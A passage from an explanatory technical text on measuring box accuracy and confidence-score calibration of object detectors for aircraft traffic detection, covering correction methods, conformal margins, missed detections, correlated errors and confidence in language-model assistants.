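Researchers on self-driving vehicles have proposed measures that distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones. The simplest divides the shared area by the area of the true box alone:

IoGT = area shared by both boxes / area of the true box

This intersection over ground truth measures the fraction of the object that the box covers. The half-size box from the earlier example scores 0.5, and the double-size box that contains the whole object scores 1. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) uses the measure to evaluate collision avoidance. The evaluation also ignores the object's category, because a vehicle has to avoid obstacles of every kind.

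The weakness of IoGT is that a box covering the entire image also scores 1. *Risk Ranked Recall* acknowledges the related problem that a detector can do well on the paper's measure and still report so many false obstacles that the vehicle cannot drive. The paper still considers such a detector safe. That is reasonable for a car that can stop, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air, and an unnecessary turn may bring it closer to other traffic. A measure for aviation would have to count false detections as a safety problem too.

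Other measures account for the observer's position. *EC-IoU* (2024) weights each part of the object by its position relative to the vehicle. Of two boxes with an IoU of about 0.7, the one that leaves out the near side of an obstacle is more dangerous. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) adjusts IoU for how much of the object the box covers and allows boxes to be somewhat too large. It also accounts for whether a collision is likely, so missing a car in the vehicle's path counts for more than missing a parked one far away.

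*USC* (2022) scores a box by how well it covers the object, both in the camera image and seen from above. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) validated this measure against collision rates in simulated driving. This check matters because a measure can seem sensible and still fail to predict accidents. However, results from simulated driving are weak evidence for aviation, where distances are longer and the other aircraft may be only a few pixels wide.

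Designers can also make the boxes larger. *Unaligned but Safe* (2022) calculates how much larger a predicted box must be to cover the whole object if its IoU with the object is at least α. In the worst case, the box covers only one end of an object that is 1/α times as wide as the box. Since the uncovered part could be on either side, the software has to extend the box on both sides, to 2/α − 1 times its original width. The same applies to the height.

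| Minimum IoU | Required width and height | Required area |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 times the original | 9 times the original |
| 0.7 | 1.86 times | 3.4 times |
| 0.9 | 1.22 times | 1.5 times |

A high IoU is therefore useful because it allows a smaller safety margin. But the guarantee depends on a minimum IoU that the software cannot check during use, and enlarging the boxes does not help when the detector misses an object.

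### What an operator can infer from the numbers

Suppose a traffic detector's manual lists a mean IoU of 0.8 and an average precision of 0.57, and the display marks a speck with a score of 0.6.

Engineers often calculate mean IoU only over detections that match a real object. If the mean is high, the pilot can infer that boxes around detected aircraft usually fitted well in the test. Missed aircraft do not lower this mean, so a detector that finds one aircraft in ten and outlines it perfectly would have a mean IoU of 1. The mean is also a poor guide to fit at a particular distance, because large, nearby aircraft can raise it while boxes around small ones fit badly.

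Engineers can use the average precision of 57% to compare this detector with another tested on the same images with the same thresholds. It is not the percentage of detections that are right or the percentage of aircraft that the detector finds. A pilot would learn more from precision and recall at the cut-off the display uses, measured separately for different distances and backgrounds.

Of the three numbers, only the live score concerns the speck itself. If the detector ranks its detections well, the pilot can infer that a detection scored 0.9 is more likely to be right than one of the same category scored 0.6. To read 0.6 as a 60% chance that an aircraft is there, the pilot would have to know that the score represents only the presence of an aircraft and that tests have shown it to be calibrated.

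## Testing whether a confidence score is accurate

To find out whether a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance, engineers run the system on images for which they know the correct answers. They collect the outputs with scores of about 0.6 and count how many were right. A score is perfectly calibrated if the two numbers agree at every value *p* from 0 to 1:

Pr(output is right, given a score of *p*) = *p*

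A test contains few outputs with exactly the same score, so engineers sort similar scores into bins and compare averages.

### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

Suppose a test of a traffic detector produces 100 detections.

| Range of scores | Mean score | Detections | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
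| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.7 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.9 | 40 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

A reliability diagram plots the share of outputs that are right against their mean score. The points for a perfectly calibrated detector lie on the diagonal. Here the first point is on the diagonal and the other four are below it, so the detector is overconfident, meaning its outputs are right less often than their scores indicate. If the points were above the diagonal, it would be underconfident.

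Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It weights the gap in each bin by the bin's share of all detections:

ECE = Σ (detections in the bin / all detections) × |share right − mean score|

In the example, this is 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.09, or 9%. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 15%. It is the more cautious measure when a single misleading score could do harm.

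Both results depend on the choice of bins. Wide bins can hide errors that cancel out, while narrow ones contain too few outputs to give a reliable estimate of the share that are correct. If detections scored 0.7 were right 70% of the time, there would still be about an 11% chance that 11 or fewer in a test of 20 were right. The largest gap in the table could therefore be partly due to chance.

### Overconfident networks in 2017 and today

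In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on tasks with two categories. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that this was not true of newer, more accurate networks. When classifying small photographs into 100 categories, an old design with five layers had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.9%, and a modern one with 110 layers had an ECE of 16.5%. On most of their other tasks, the ECE was between 4% and 10%.

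The researchers suggest that training causes the overconfidence. Once a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can reduce its loss further by raising the scores of answers that are already right. Its scores then rise faster than its accuracy on new images. In one network, errors on new images fell from 29% to 27% during training while its probabilities got worse. The researchers stress that they did not prove this explanation.

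Recent tests show large differences in calibration between detector designs. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, a 2026 comparison of detectors for self-driving cars, found consistently low calibration errors for YOLO detectors. DETR, which uses the transformer architecture common in language models, had the largest errors of the designs tested. Confidence scores generally became less reliable in poor visibility.

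Detectors with related designs can still differ widely in calibration. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues tested 14 detectors on COCO. Two relatives of DETR, Deformable DETR and UP-DETR, had calibration errors of 12.7% and 34.4%, on a measure explained below. More accurate detectors were not always better calibrated either. EVA, one of the most accurate in the test, had an error of 17.4%, higher than that of the much less accurate Deformable DETR. Engineers therefore have to test the particular detector they plan to use.

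### When a detection counts as right

A classifier's answer is either the correct category or not. Whether a detection is right also depends on the IoU threshold that engineers choose.

Suppose 100 detections have the correct category and a score of 0.8. Of these, 80 have an IoU of at least 0.5, and 55 of those have an IoU of at least 0.75. If engineers require an IoU of 0.5, 80 detections are right and the score is perfectly calibrated. If they require 0.75, only 55 are right and the score is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

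Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020) measured this effect on real detectors in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*. When they raised the required IoU from 0.6 to 0.75 without changing the detectors, the calibration error rose from 19.2% to 32.5% for Faster R-CNN and from 11.7% to 26.1% for R-FCN.

A manual that describes a score as calibrated should therefore state the IoU threshold. For a pilot, even 0.5 may be too strict, since a useful box around a distant aircraft can fail it. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) also finds IoU unsuitable for judging detections of people who appear tiny in infrared drone images. It trains the detector's scores against a different measure of how well two boxes match.

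The true boxes may also be incomplete. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel four widely used image collections for *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. The number of labelled objects rose by 40% in COCO's validation images and by 60% in KITTI, a collection of street scenes. Most of the added objects were small, partly hidden or crowded together, and some came from areas that the original labellers had deliberately left out.

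Missing labels can make a detector look more overconfident than it is. If a detector gives 100 detections a score of 0.8 and 80 of them are real objects, its score is accurate. But if the labellers overlooked eight of those objects, the test counts only 72 detections as correct. Labellers are likely to overlook distant aircraft. Penquitt and colleagues also asked at least 11 people to name the category of each object and kept the spread of their answers, which shows where people disagree about the right category.

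### Calibration errors for detectors

Küppers and colleagues adapted ECE to detectors by replacing accuracy with precision. Their detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) can also group detections by the position and size of their boxes, because a score may be too high near the edge of the image and too low in the middle. These extra divisions greatly increase the number of bins. Eight divisions each for score, horizontal position and vertical position produce 512 bins, many of which will contain few detections. Results with different numbers of bins are not comparable.

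D-ECE treats a box that barely passes the IoU threshold like one that fits perfectly. In *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) therefore proposed a localisation-aware version, LaECE. In each bin, it compares the mean score with this product:

precision × mean IoU of the correct detections

If detections scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time and the correct ones have a mean IoU of 0.75, the score is calibrated under D-ECE. It is 20 points too high under LaECE, which compares it with precision multiplied by mean IoU (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6). Oksuz and colleagues calculate the error for each category separately and average the results, so that common categories do not dominate.

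They also improved the result without improving the detector, by adding meaningless one-pixel boxes with a score of 0. These boxes are never right, so they count as perfectly calibrated and lower the average error. Adding 900 of them to the 100 detections in the first table would reduce the ECE from 9% to 0.9%. Real detectors also produce many extra boxes. One averaged 86 boxes per image, although the images contained about seven objects each. Engineers should therefore discard detections below the display's cut-off before measuring calibration.

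Kuzucu and colleagues criticise the usual way of testing object detectors' confidence scores. Researchers often calculate D-ECE for detections with scores above 0.3 but average precision for the 100 highest-scoring detections in each image, so the two results describe different sets of detections. The fixed cut-off also favours some detectors. The detector with the worst D-ECE at a cut-off of 0.3 had the best at 0.7.

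Their second objection is that both measures ignore how well a box fits if it fails the IoU threshold. They propose LaECE₀, which has no threshold and compares the score directly with the IoU. The table shows the ideal score under each measure for their example of two boxes around cars, with a threshold of 0.5 for the first two measures.

| IoU of the box | D-ECE | LaECE | LaECE₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
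| 0.74 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |

LaECE₀ makes the score more informative for software that uses the edges of the box. It is less suitable for a pilot, who mainly wants to know whether an aircraft is there. D-ECE with a lenient threshold is closer to what the pilot needs.

Researchers have not agreed on one measure. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) still uses both D-ECE and LaECE, with 25 bins each, to test detectors that locate objects in three dimensions. Neither measure counts missed objects, which have no score.

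### Three ways to correct the scores

Engineers can correct miscalibrated scores without retraining the network. They run the trained detector on labelled images from outside its training set, record each score and whether the detection was correct, and fit a function that converts the original scores into more accurate ones. They then check the result on a third set of images.

**Temperature scaling** divides all the network's raw values by the same number *T* before softmax turns them into scores. Engineers choose the *T* that makes the scores fit the recorded results best. If the raw values for three categories are 3, 1 and 0, softmax gives the first a score of 0.84. With *T* = 2, the values become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the score falls to 0.63. The first category still has the highest score, so the label does not change. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5%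 to 1.3%.

**Platt scaling** also shifts the scores. If *z* is the raw value behind a single score, the new score is:

*q* = σ(*az* + *b*)

As before, σ converts a raw value into a number between 0 and 1. Engineers fit *a* and *b* to the data. The shift *b* matters for detectors that score each category independently. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a raw value of 0, and 0 divided by any temperature is still 0, so temperature scaling can never change it. If detections with this score are right only 30% of the time, Platt scaling can lower the score to about 0.3 with *a* = 1 and *b* = −0.85.

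*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) used object detectors' scores to estimate how likely a region of an image was to be free of objects. For regions of 1,000 pixels, the calibration error was 99%. Temperature scaling reduced it only to 54%, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.2%. One would expect these results if the estimates were close to 0 and the regions were almost always empty, because temperature scaling can raise such estimates to 0.5 at most. The correction worked only for regions of the size used to fit it.

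**Isotonic regression** fits a series of steps that never fall as the score rises. Suppose detections scored 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 are right 45%, 60%, 50% and 75% of the time, with equally many in each group. Detections scored 0.7 are right less often than those scored 0.6, so the method merges the two groups and changes both scores to 0.55. It can follow a more complicated pattern than the other two methods, but it needs more data and removes some distinctions between scores.

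Kuzucu and colleagues compared the three methods on one detector, fitting each method separately for every category. The table shows LaECE₀ on COCO and on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes.

| Correction | COCO | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 20.3% |
| Temperature scaling | 10.6% | 12.7% |
| Platt scaling | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Isotonic regression | 7.7% | 9.0% |

Isotonic regression reduced the errors of all 14 detectors, from 10.6–34.4% to 6.7–8.9%. Guo and colleagues had found the opposite order for classifiers, with temperature scaling clearly better than isotonic regression on the 100-category photographs. They fitted the methods on only 5,000 images, about 50 per category, which may have been too few for isotonic regression, the more flexible method.

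The images used for fitting also have to resemble those the detector will process. Without correction, the detector had a D-ECE of 12.8% on COCO. Isotonic regression fitted on other COCO images reduced this to 1.3%, but fitting it on a different photograph collection raised the error to 14.2%. Engineers who correct a traffic detector with images from another camera could make its confidence scores less accurate.

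A correction fitted for one kind of calibration can also leave another kind poor or make it worse. Platt scaling fitted for D-ECE reduced it from 12.8% to 0.9% but raised LaECE from 13.2% to 16.3%. Isotonic regression fitted for LaECE reduced it to 8.9% but left D-ECE at 10.2%. Designers therefore have to decide what the score should mean to the operator before they correct it.

These methods change only the confidence scores, so they don't move boxes or find missed aircraft. Platt scaling preserves the order of scores within a category as long as *a* is positive, so average precision stays the same. But the display's cut-off has to change with the scores. In the example with *b* = −0.85, an old score of 0.7 becomes 0.5. If engineers left the cut-off at 0.5, the display would hide every detection that used to score between 0.5 and 0.7.

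Engineers should correct the scores that operators see. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that Faster R-CNN's scores for object categories were too low when they left the network and too high after the software filtered the bounding boxes. In a traffic display, the tracker also decides which detections reach the pilot, so testing the network alone does not show whether the displayed score is calibrated.

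### Calibrated scores that say nothing

A score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for deciding which outputs to check. If a model is right 90% of the time and gives every output a score of 0.9, its calibration error is 0, but its right and wrong outputs have the same score.

This score can be compared with two others for the same 100 outputs, 90 of which are right. The second score is 0.95 for 80 outputs, of which 76 are right, and 0.7 for the other 20, of which 14 are right. The third score is half the second for every output. An operator has time to check 20 outputs and chooses those with the lowest scores.

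| | Always 0.9 | 0.95 or 0.7 | 0.475 or 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| Errors found in 20 checks | 2 of 10 on average | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.080 | 0.285 |

The third score is badly calibrated but separates right from wrong outputs as well as the second, and engineers can double it to get the second. No such correction works for the constant score, because any function of it gives every output the same value and so cannot identify which outputs should score 0.7. Correcting scores therefore does little to help an operator choose what to check.

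A common measure of separation is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. This probability is 0.5 for the constant score, no better than a coin toss, and 0.72 for the other two scores.

The Brier score in the last row reflects both qualities. It is the mean of (score − result)², where the result is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) adapts it to object detectors by averaging over the real objects instead of the detections. A missed object then receives the maximum penalty, whereas D-ECE does not count it.

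### Boxes with a guaranteed margin

The methods so far adjust the score. Conformal prediction can instead enlarge the bounding boxes until a chosen share of them, such as 90%, contain the whole object. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) applies it to railway signals. Many secondary lines in France have no signalling display in the cab, so drivers must watch for signals beside the track. An AI assistant would first locate a signal and then recognise what it shows, and recognition may fail if the box cuts off part of the signal.

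The simplest of their methods has four steps:

1. Run the finished detector on labelled images that it has not seen, and match its boxes with the true ones. The researchers required an IoU of 0.3.
2. For each pair, measure how many pixels the true box extends beyond the predicted one on the worst side.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest. With *n* pairs and an accepted failure rate of α, take the error at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
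4. Enlarge every new box by that number of pixels on all four sides.

Suppose engineers have 19 pairs and accept a failure rate of 10%. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position 20 × 0.9 = 18. If that error is 9 pixels, they expand every new box by 9 pixels on each side. This works because the error of a new box is equally likely to fall in any of 20 places in the order, and in 18 of them it is no larger than the 18th error.

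The reasoning holds however the detector works and whether or not its scores are calibrated. But the new images have to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning they could have come in any order from the same source. A margin measured on clear days is not guaranteed to hold in haze. Neighbouring video frames are also a problem, because a thousand images of one aircraft contain much less information than images of a thousand aircraft. Andéol and colleagues left at least five seconds between the detections they used, to avoid showing the same signal repeatedly.

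A fixed margin enlarges small boxes proportionally more than large ones. With 9 pixels added on each side, a box around an aircraft 1 kilometre away would widen from 38 to 56 pixels, and a box around an aircraft 3 kilometres away would widen from 13 to 31. Engineers can instead set the margin as a percentage of the box's size, but large boxes may then become too big to be useful.

The researchers took 3,414 images from videos of 41 French railway lines. They first applied the method to three detectors without further training, using 1,914 images to set the margins and 1,500 to test them. The enlarged boxes contained between 92% and 99% of the detected signals, compared with a target of 90%. Their "stretch", the square root of the factor by which their area grew, was between 1.35 and 1.81, meaning they became roughly that many times as wide and as tall.

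This guarantee covers only signals that the detector finds. YOLOv5m needed the smallest margin, partly because it drew few boxes and those fitted well, but it had the lowest average precision of the three detectors. Unlike DiffusionDet, it had received extra training on railway images. To account for missed signals too, Andéol and colleagues also set margins for all signals with a related method called conformal risk control. The table shows the stretch for fixed margins.

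| What the margin should achieve on average | DiffusionDet | YOLOv5m |
|---|---|---|
| Cover 90% of detected signals completely | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| Cover 90% of all signals completely | 3.22 | 13.06 |
| Cover 90% of the area of all signals | 1.56 | 12.25 |

A stretch of 13 gives a box about 170 times its original area. The box covers a missed signal only because it grew from a box around something else, so it does not show where the signal is. For YOLOv5m without the extra training, no margin was large enough, because too many images with signals had no box to enlarge.

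Very low failure rates also require a lot of data. The list must be long enough to contain the position in step 3, so engineers need at least 1/α − 1 matched pairs for a failure rate of α. That is 9 pairs for 10%, 99 for 1% and 999,999 for one in a million. Andéol and colleagues think conformal prediction alone is unlikely to reach the low risks that certified systems need.

An enlarged box could help software keep an aircraft clear of an obstacle, but a pilot still depends on the confidence score to judge whether the speck inside the box is an aircraft.

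## Errors that a confidence score does not show

A traffic detector can pass a calibration test and still mislead a pilot. The test averages over many detections and leaves out the aircraft that the detector missed. It also usually treats each detection separately, although the pilot sees a track built from many images.

### Good averages and bad conditions

Suppose engineers test a detector that has to work by day and at dusk, unlike Daedalean's, which is for daytime only. In the test, 1,000 detections score 0.9.

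| | Detections | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 500 | 490 | 98% |
| Dusk | 500 | 410 | 82% |
| Together | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The score is perfectly calibrated over the whole test, but it is 8 points too low by day and 8 points too high at dusk, when the detector makes 90 of its 100 errors. Its overall calibration also depends on when people fly. If 80% of a pilot's detections came at dusk, detections with a score of 0.9 would be right only about 85% of the time.

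A correction fitted to the whole test cannot solve this, because it changes every 0.9 to the same new score. Engineers can check and correct the scores separately for each condition, which would change 0.9 to 0.98 by day and to 0.82 at dusk. The software then has to identify the condition, for example from the time and the brightness of the image. Cima and colleagues suggest also measuring brightness and contrast in separate parts of the image, since one region may be too dark for the detector even when the overall brightness is normal.

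Besides light, calibration can vary with the object's category, size and place in the image, according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors in changed conditions. As with narrow bins, dividing the test detections by all of these conditions leaves few in each group. If a group has only 12 detections and such detections are right 82% of the time, there is a 34% chance that at least 11 are right, in which case the engineers would see no problem. They also can't check how calibration varies with a condition that nobody recorded.

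### Unfamiliar objects and conditions

A network can give a high score to an object unlike anything in its training images, because softmax only compares the categories with each other. If an object produces raw values of 4 for rotorcraft, 1 for fixed-wing, 0 for drone and 0 for "no object", the score for rotorcraft is 0.92. Raw values of 0, −3, −4 and −4 give the same score, because only the differences between them count. Softmax cannot give every category a low score at once, and the network learns what "no object" looks like only from the backgrounds in its training images.

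Daedalean's network made an error of this kind when it marked a traffic cone as a helicopter. If every cone-like shape in the test images was part of a helicopter, like the one on the R66, high scores for such shapes would look correct in the test. Cima and colleagues report that the network consistently detected cones as helicopters, so the error was systematic. They use the case to illustrate what the network had learned, not to measure overconfidence.

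Daedalean's system suppresses its output below 300 feet, partly to avoid alerts about traffic on the ground. That rule would also remove many detections of cones, but it would not help with an unfamiliar object in the air.

The cone is an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the data on which engineers trained and tested the model. Cima and colleagues point out that a network's estimate of its own uncertainty is only meaningful for inputs that resemble those data. They also retell a folk story about a network that was supposed to find tanks but relied entirely on the time of day. If tanks and time of day were linked in the test photographs as they were in the training photographs, the network's confidence scores could be perfectly calibrated in the test and still be useless in the field.

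Researchers first studied changed conditions mostly by adding artificial noise, blur or weather to images, and found that accuracy fell sharply. Kuzucu and colleagues later tested corrected confidence scores on street scenes with artificial fog. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), isotonic regression improved the scores in their test, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

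*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* tested detectors on images of real weather. The detectors were trained on 12,424 images of clear days and then tested on images of fog, rain, snow and night without further training. The table shows their calibration errors.

| | Clear day | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
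| Faster R-CNN | 20.2% | 24.4% | 28.4% | 23.7% | 25.6% |
| DETR | 43.8% | 53.1% | 54.8% | 53.9% | 57.9% |

The scores of Faster R-CNN and DETR became less reliable in all four conditions, but they were already unreliable on clear days. DETR's mAP in clear weather was only 28%, compared with 60% for YOLOv8n, so its figures may reflect how it was trained here more than its design. YOLOv8n's error hardly changed, but this is less reassuring than it seems because the measure leaves out the objects the model missed.

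Engineers can add cones to the training images, or correct the confidence scores using labelled images from the new conditions. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* notes that correction is difficult without such labels. Both methods work only for objects and conditions that someone has already identified. For others, a separate monitor has to detect that the input is unfamiliar.

### Missed aircraft

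A detector assigns confidence scores only to the boxes it draws, so an aircraft it misses has no score. An empty display can mean either that no aircraft is present or that the detector has missed one.

How much a pilot can infer from an empty display depends on how many aircraft the detector finds. Suppose an aircraft is in view 1% of the time and the detector never produces false detections.

| Share of aircraft the detector finds | Chance of an aircraft when the display is empty |
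|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.5% |
| None | 1% |

A pilot whose detector misses every aircraft is ten times as likely to have an undetected aircraft ahead as a pilot whose detector finds 90% of them, and nothing on the screen distinguishes the two cases.

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* shows how large this effect can be in night images. The table gives YOLOv8n's calibration error and the share of objects it found.

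| | Clear day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Cars found | 70% | 52% |
| People found | 45% | 25% |
| Buses found | 49% | 9% |
| Calibration error | 1.6% | 1.4% |

The detector missed far more objects at night, while its calibration error fell slightly. The night images contained only 57 buses, and the detector found five of them, so the figure for buses is rough. The night images also came from a different collection, so darkness may not explain the whole drop in detection. Oksuz and colleagues showed in 2023 that large numbers of boxes with scores near 0 can make the average calibration error look good, which may partly explain the very low errors here.

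Misses can increase when scores fall but the cut-off stays the same. An aircraft that would score 0.6 by day might score 0.4 in haze, and a display with a cut-off of 0.5 would hide it. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* makes this point about earlier studies that set their cut-offs on images like those used in training. Such cut-offs do not guarantee any particular miss rate in other conditions. In one of these studies, by Oksuz and colleagues, most of the errors that a version of Faster R-CNN made in new conditions were missed objects.

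One remedy is to show detections below the cut-off. Cima and colleagues suggest showing where in the image confidence was highest when the system reports nothing, as long as the scores are calibrated. The display could faintly shade that part of the sky. This would produce many false alarms, since about seven in ten shaded areas with a calibrated score of 0.3 would contain no aircraft. It would also miss any aircraft that the network scores near 0. Cima and colleagues show a 12-megapixel image in which a helicopter occupies a single pixel, and changing the cut-off cannot recover detail that the camera did not record.

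The designer can at least make sure that the crew can tell a failed system from one that has found no traffic. In their safety analysis, Cima and colleagues classify a total failure as "minor" if the system warns the crew, instead of "major" or "hazardous". They assume that a crew who know the system has failed will look for traffic themselves. The crew would get no such warning if the detector still worked but found only half of the aircraft.

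### The same error in successive images

Pilots may trust a symbol more when it has been on the display for some time. But ten detections in a row confirm each other only if the detector's errors in different images are independent.

Suppose 1,000 objects that are not aircraft pass in front of the camera, and the detector marks them as aircraft in 10% of images on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that it marks a randomly chosen object in ten successive images is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Now suppose that 50 of the objects look so much like aircraft that the detector marks them every time, and that it marks the other 950 in about 5.3% of images. The average is still 10%, but the chance that it marks a randomly chosen object in ten successive images is now 5%.

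Cima and colleagues describe two kinds of error. Some depend on tiny details of one image, and changing a single pixel might remove them. Others occur because the training data contained few similar scenes or because the scene is hard, and these tend to persist from one image to the next. In the second or so it takes to capture ten images, an aircraft 3 kilometres away, approaching head-on at the speeds used earlier, comes only about 100 metres closer and its image grows by half a pixel, so whatever caused an error in the first image will usually still be there in the tenth.

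A tracker removes many of the brief errors, but it may promote a lasting one, such as the cone, to a confirmed track.

Lasting errors also affect a track's estimated position. Common tracking methods, such as the Kalman filter, combine successive measurements and normally assume that their errors are uncorrelated. If the errors in any two of *n* images have a correlation of ρ, averaging the images is worth only as much as averaging this number of independent ones:

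*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | Independent images that ten images are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |

Suppose each box is typically five pixels off. A tracker that assumes independent errors would estimate that averaging ten images reduces the error to 1.6 pixels. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces it only to 3.7 pixels, so the system would send the display less than half the true uncertainty.

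Engineers can measure the correlation on test videos and build it into the tracker, so that its confidence grows more slowly. They can also test whole tracks instead of single images by counting how many confirmed tracks belong to real aircraft. This second test requires videos of many different objects.

None of this removes an error that is present in every image. Waiting for the view to change can help, but ten detections spaced five seconds apart take 45 seconds, and the two aircraft would meet in 29. A sensor that fails for different reasons, such as radar, gives better confirmation than more images from the same camera.

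### Confidence in language-model assistants

A detector produces its score as part of each detection. For a language model that answers in free text, designers have to choose how to obtain one. Suppose an assistant recommends diverting to Hanover. There are three common ways to attach a confidence score to that answer:

- **Stated confidence:** the model writes a number along with its answer, such as "90% sure".
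- **Token probability:** software reads the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of the answer, which are words or pieces of words. If "Hanover" consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, their geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.
- **Agreement:** software asks the same question several times. If seven answers out of ten are "Hanover", the score is 0.7.

None of these directly measures whether Hanover is a good choice. Stated confidence is text the model generates, like the rest of its answer. A token probability applies to particular words, so it can be low for a correct answer that the model could have worded in several ways. Agreement shows how consistently the model answers, but a model can repeat the same mistake.

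**Stated confidence** has long tended to be too high. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure* found that four older systems, including GPT-4o, gave a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 for 88% to 94% of their wrong answers on China's nursing exam. Newer models differ widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

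Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models a folder of financial documents and 41 questions, and ran each question three times. With only the relevant documents in the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was at least 90% for all 123 answers and averaged 98.5%, but only 83% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5 was well calibrated when its stated confidence was at least 90%. Its confidence in those answers averaged 94.5%, and 95% of them were right. But of the 20 answers for which its stated confidence was between 80% and 89%, only 65% were right. The automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, so the models may have been less overconfident than these figures suggest.

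A model's stated confidence can be far too high and still help people decide what to work on. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures and estimate its chance of resolving each one. Its average estimate for the 87 valid problems was 62%, but it resolved only 9 (10%). It resolved 4 of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. The model made these estimates before attempting the problems, which may be harder than judging a finished answer.

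In some tests, **token probabilities** seem to separate right from wrong answers better than stated confidence does. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested three small models on factual questions. The chance that a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one was 0.82 for a measure based on the answer's first token, 0.79 for agreement in meaning and 0.70 for stated confidence.

The prompt can affect how well token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five small models fixed and changed only the text before them. Token probabilities separated right from wrong answers poorly when they were read after the bare question (0.57), but better than stated confidence (0.70) when they were read after the prompt that had produced the answers (0.76). The average token score also rose from 0.15 to 0.73. Designers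 therefore have to retest an assistant's confidence scores when they change its instructions.

A model's repeated answers can agree and still be wrong, because they can repeat the same error, as successive images from one camera can. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. On difficult four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs for 77% of the questions, and that answer was wrong for 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave consistent answers less often but was about as accurate.

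Some of this agreement came from the layout of the questions. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini kept choosing the same answer text on only 35% of 48 questions. An answer from a different company's model is not a fully independent check either. On 15 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option ten times, about twice as often as expected by chance. Sánchez also found that models from six companies tended to fail on the same questions, though the strength of the effect depended on the grading.

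An operator most needs the confidence score when they disagree with the assistant, but it may work worst then, even if it looks useful over all questions. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied quiz teams of experienced players and AI agents, many of them built on older models such as GPT-4.1. When the players and an agent disagreed, using the agent's confidence to choose between their answers worked little better than chance. When two agents disagreed, the more confident one could also be wrong. Asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%.

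Further training can reduce the problem. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this on a score that averaged the stated confidence of the answers that agreed. Training reduced the calibration error from 17.6% to 9.7% on familiar kinds of question, and from 30.5% to a still large 18.2% on unfamiliar ones. Developers can also check the scores on the operator's own task, separately for each kind of question, but emergencies are rare, so an airline would collect results on them slowly.

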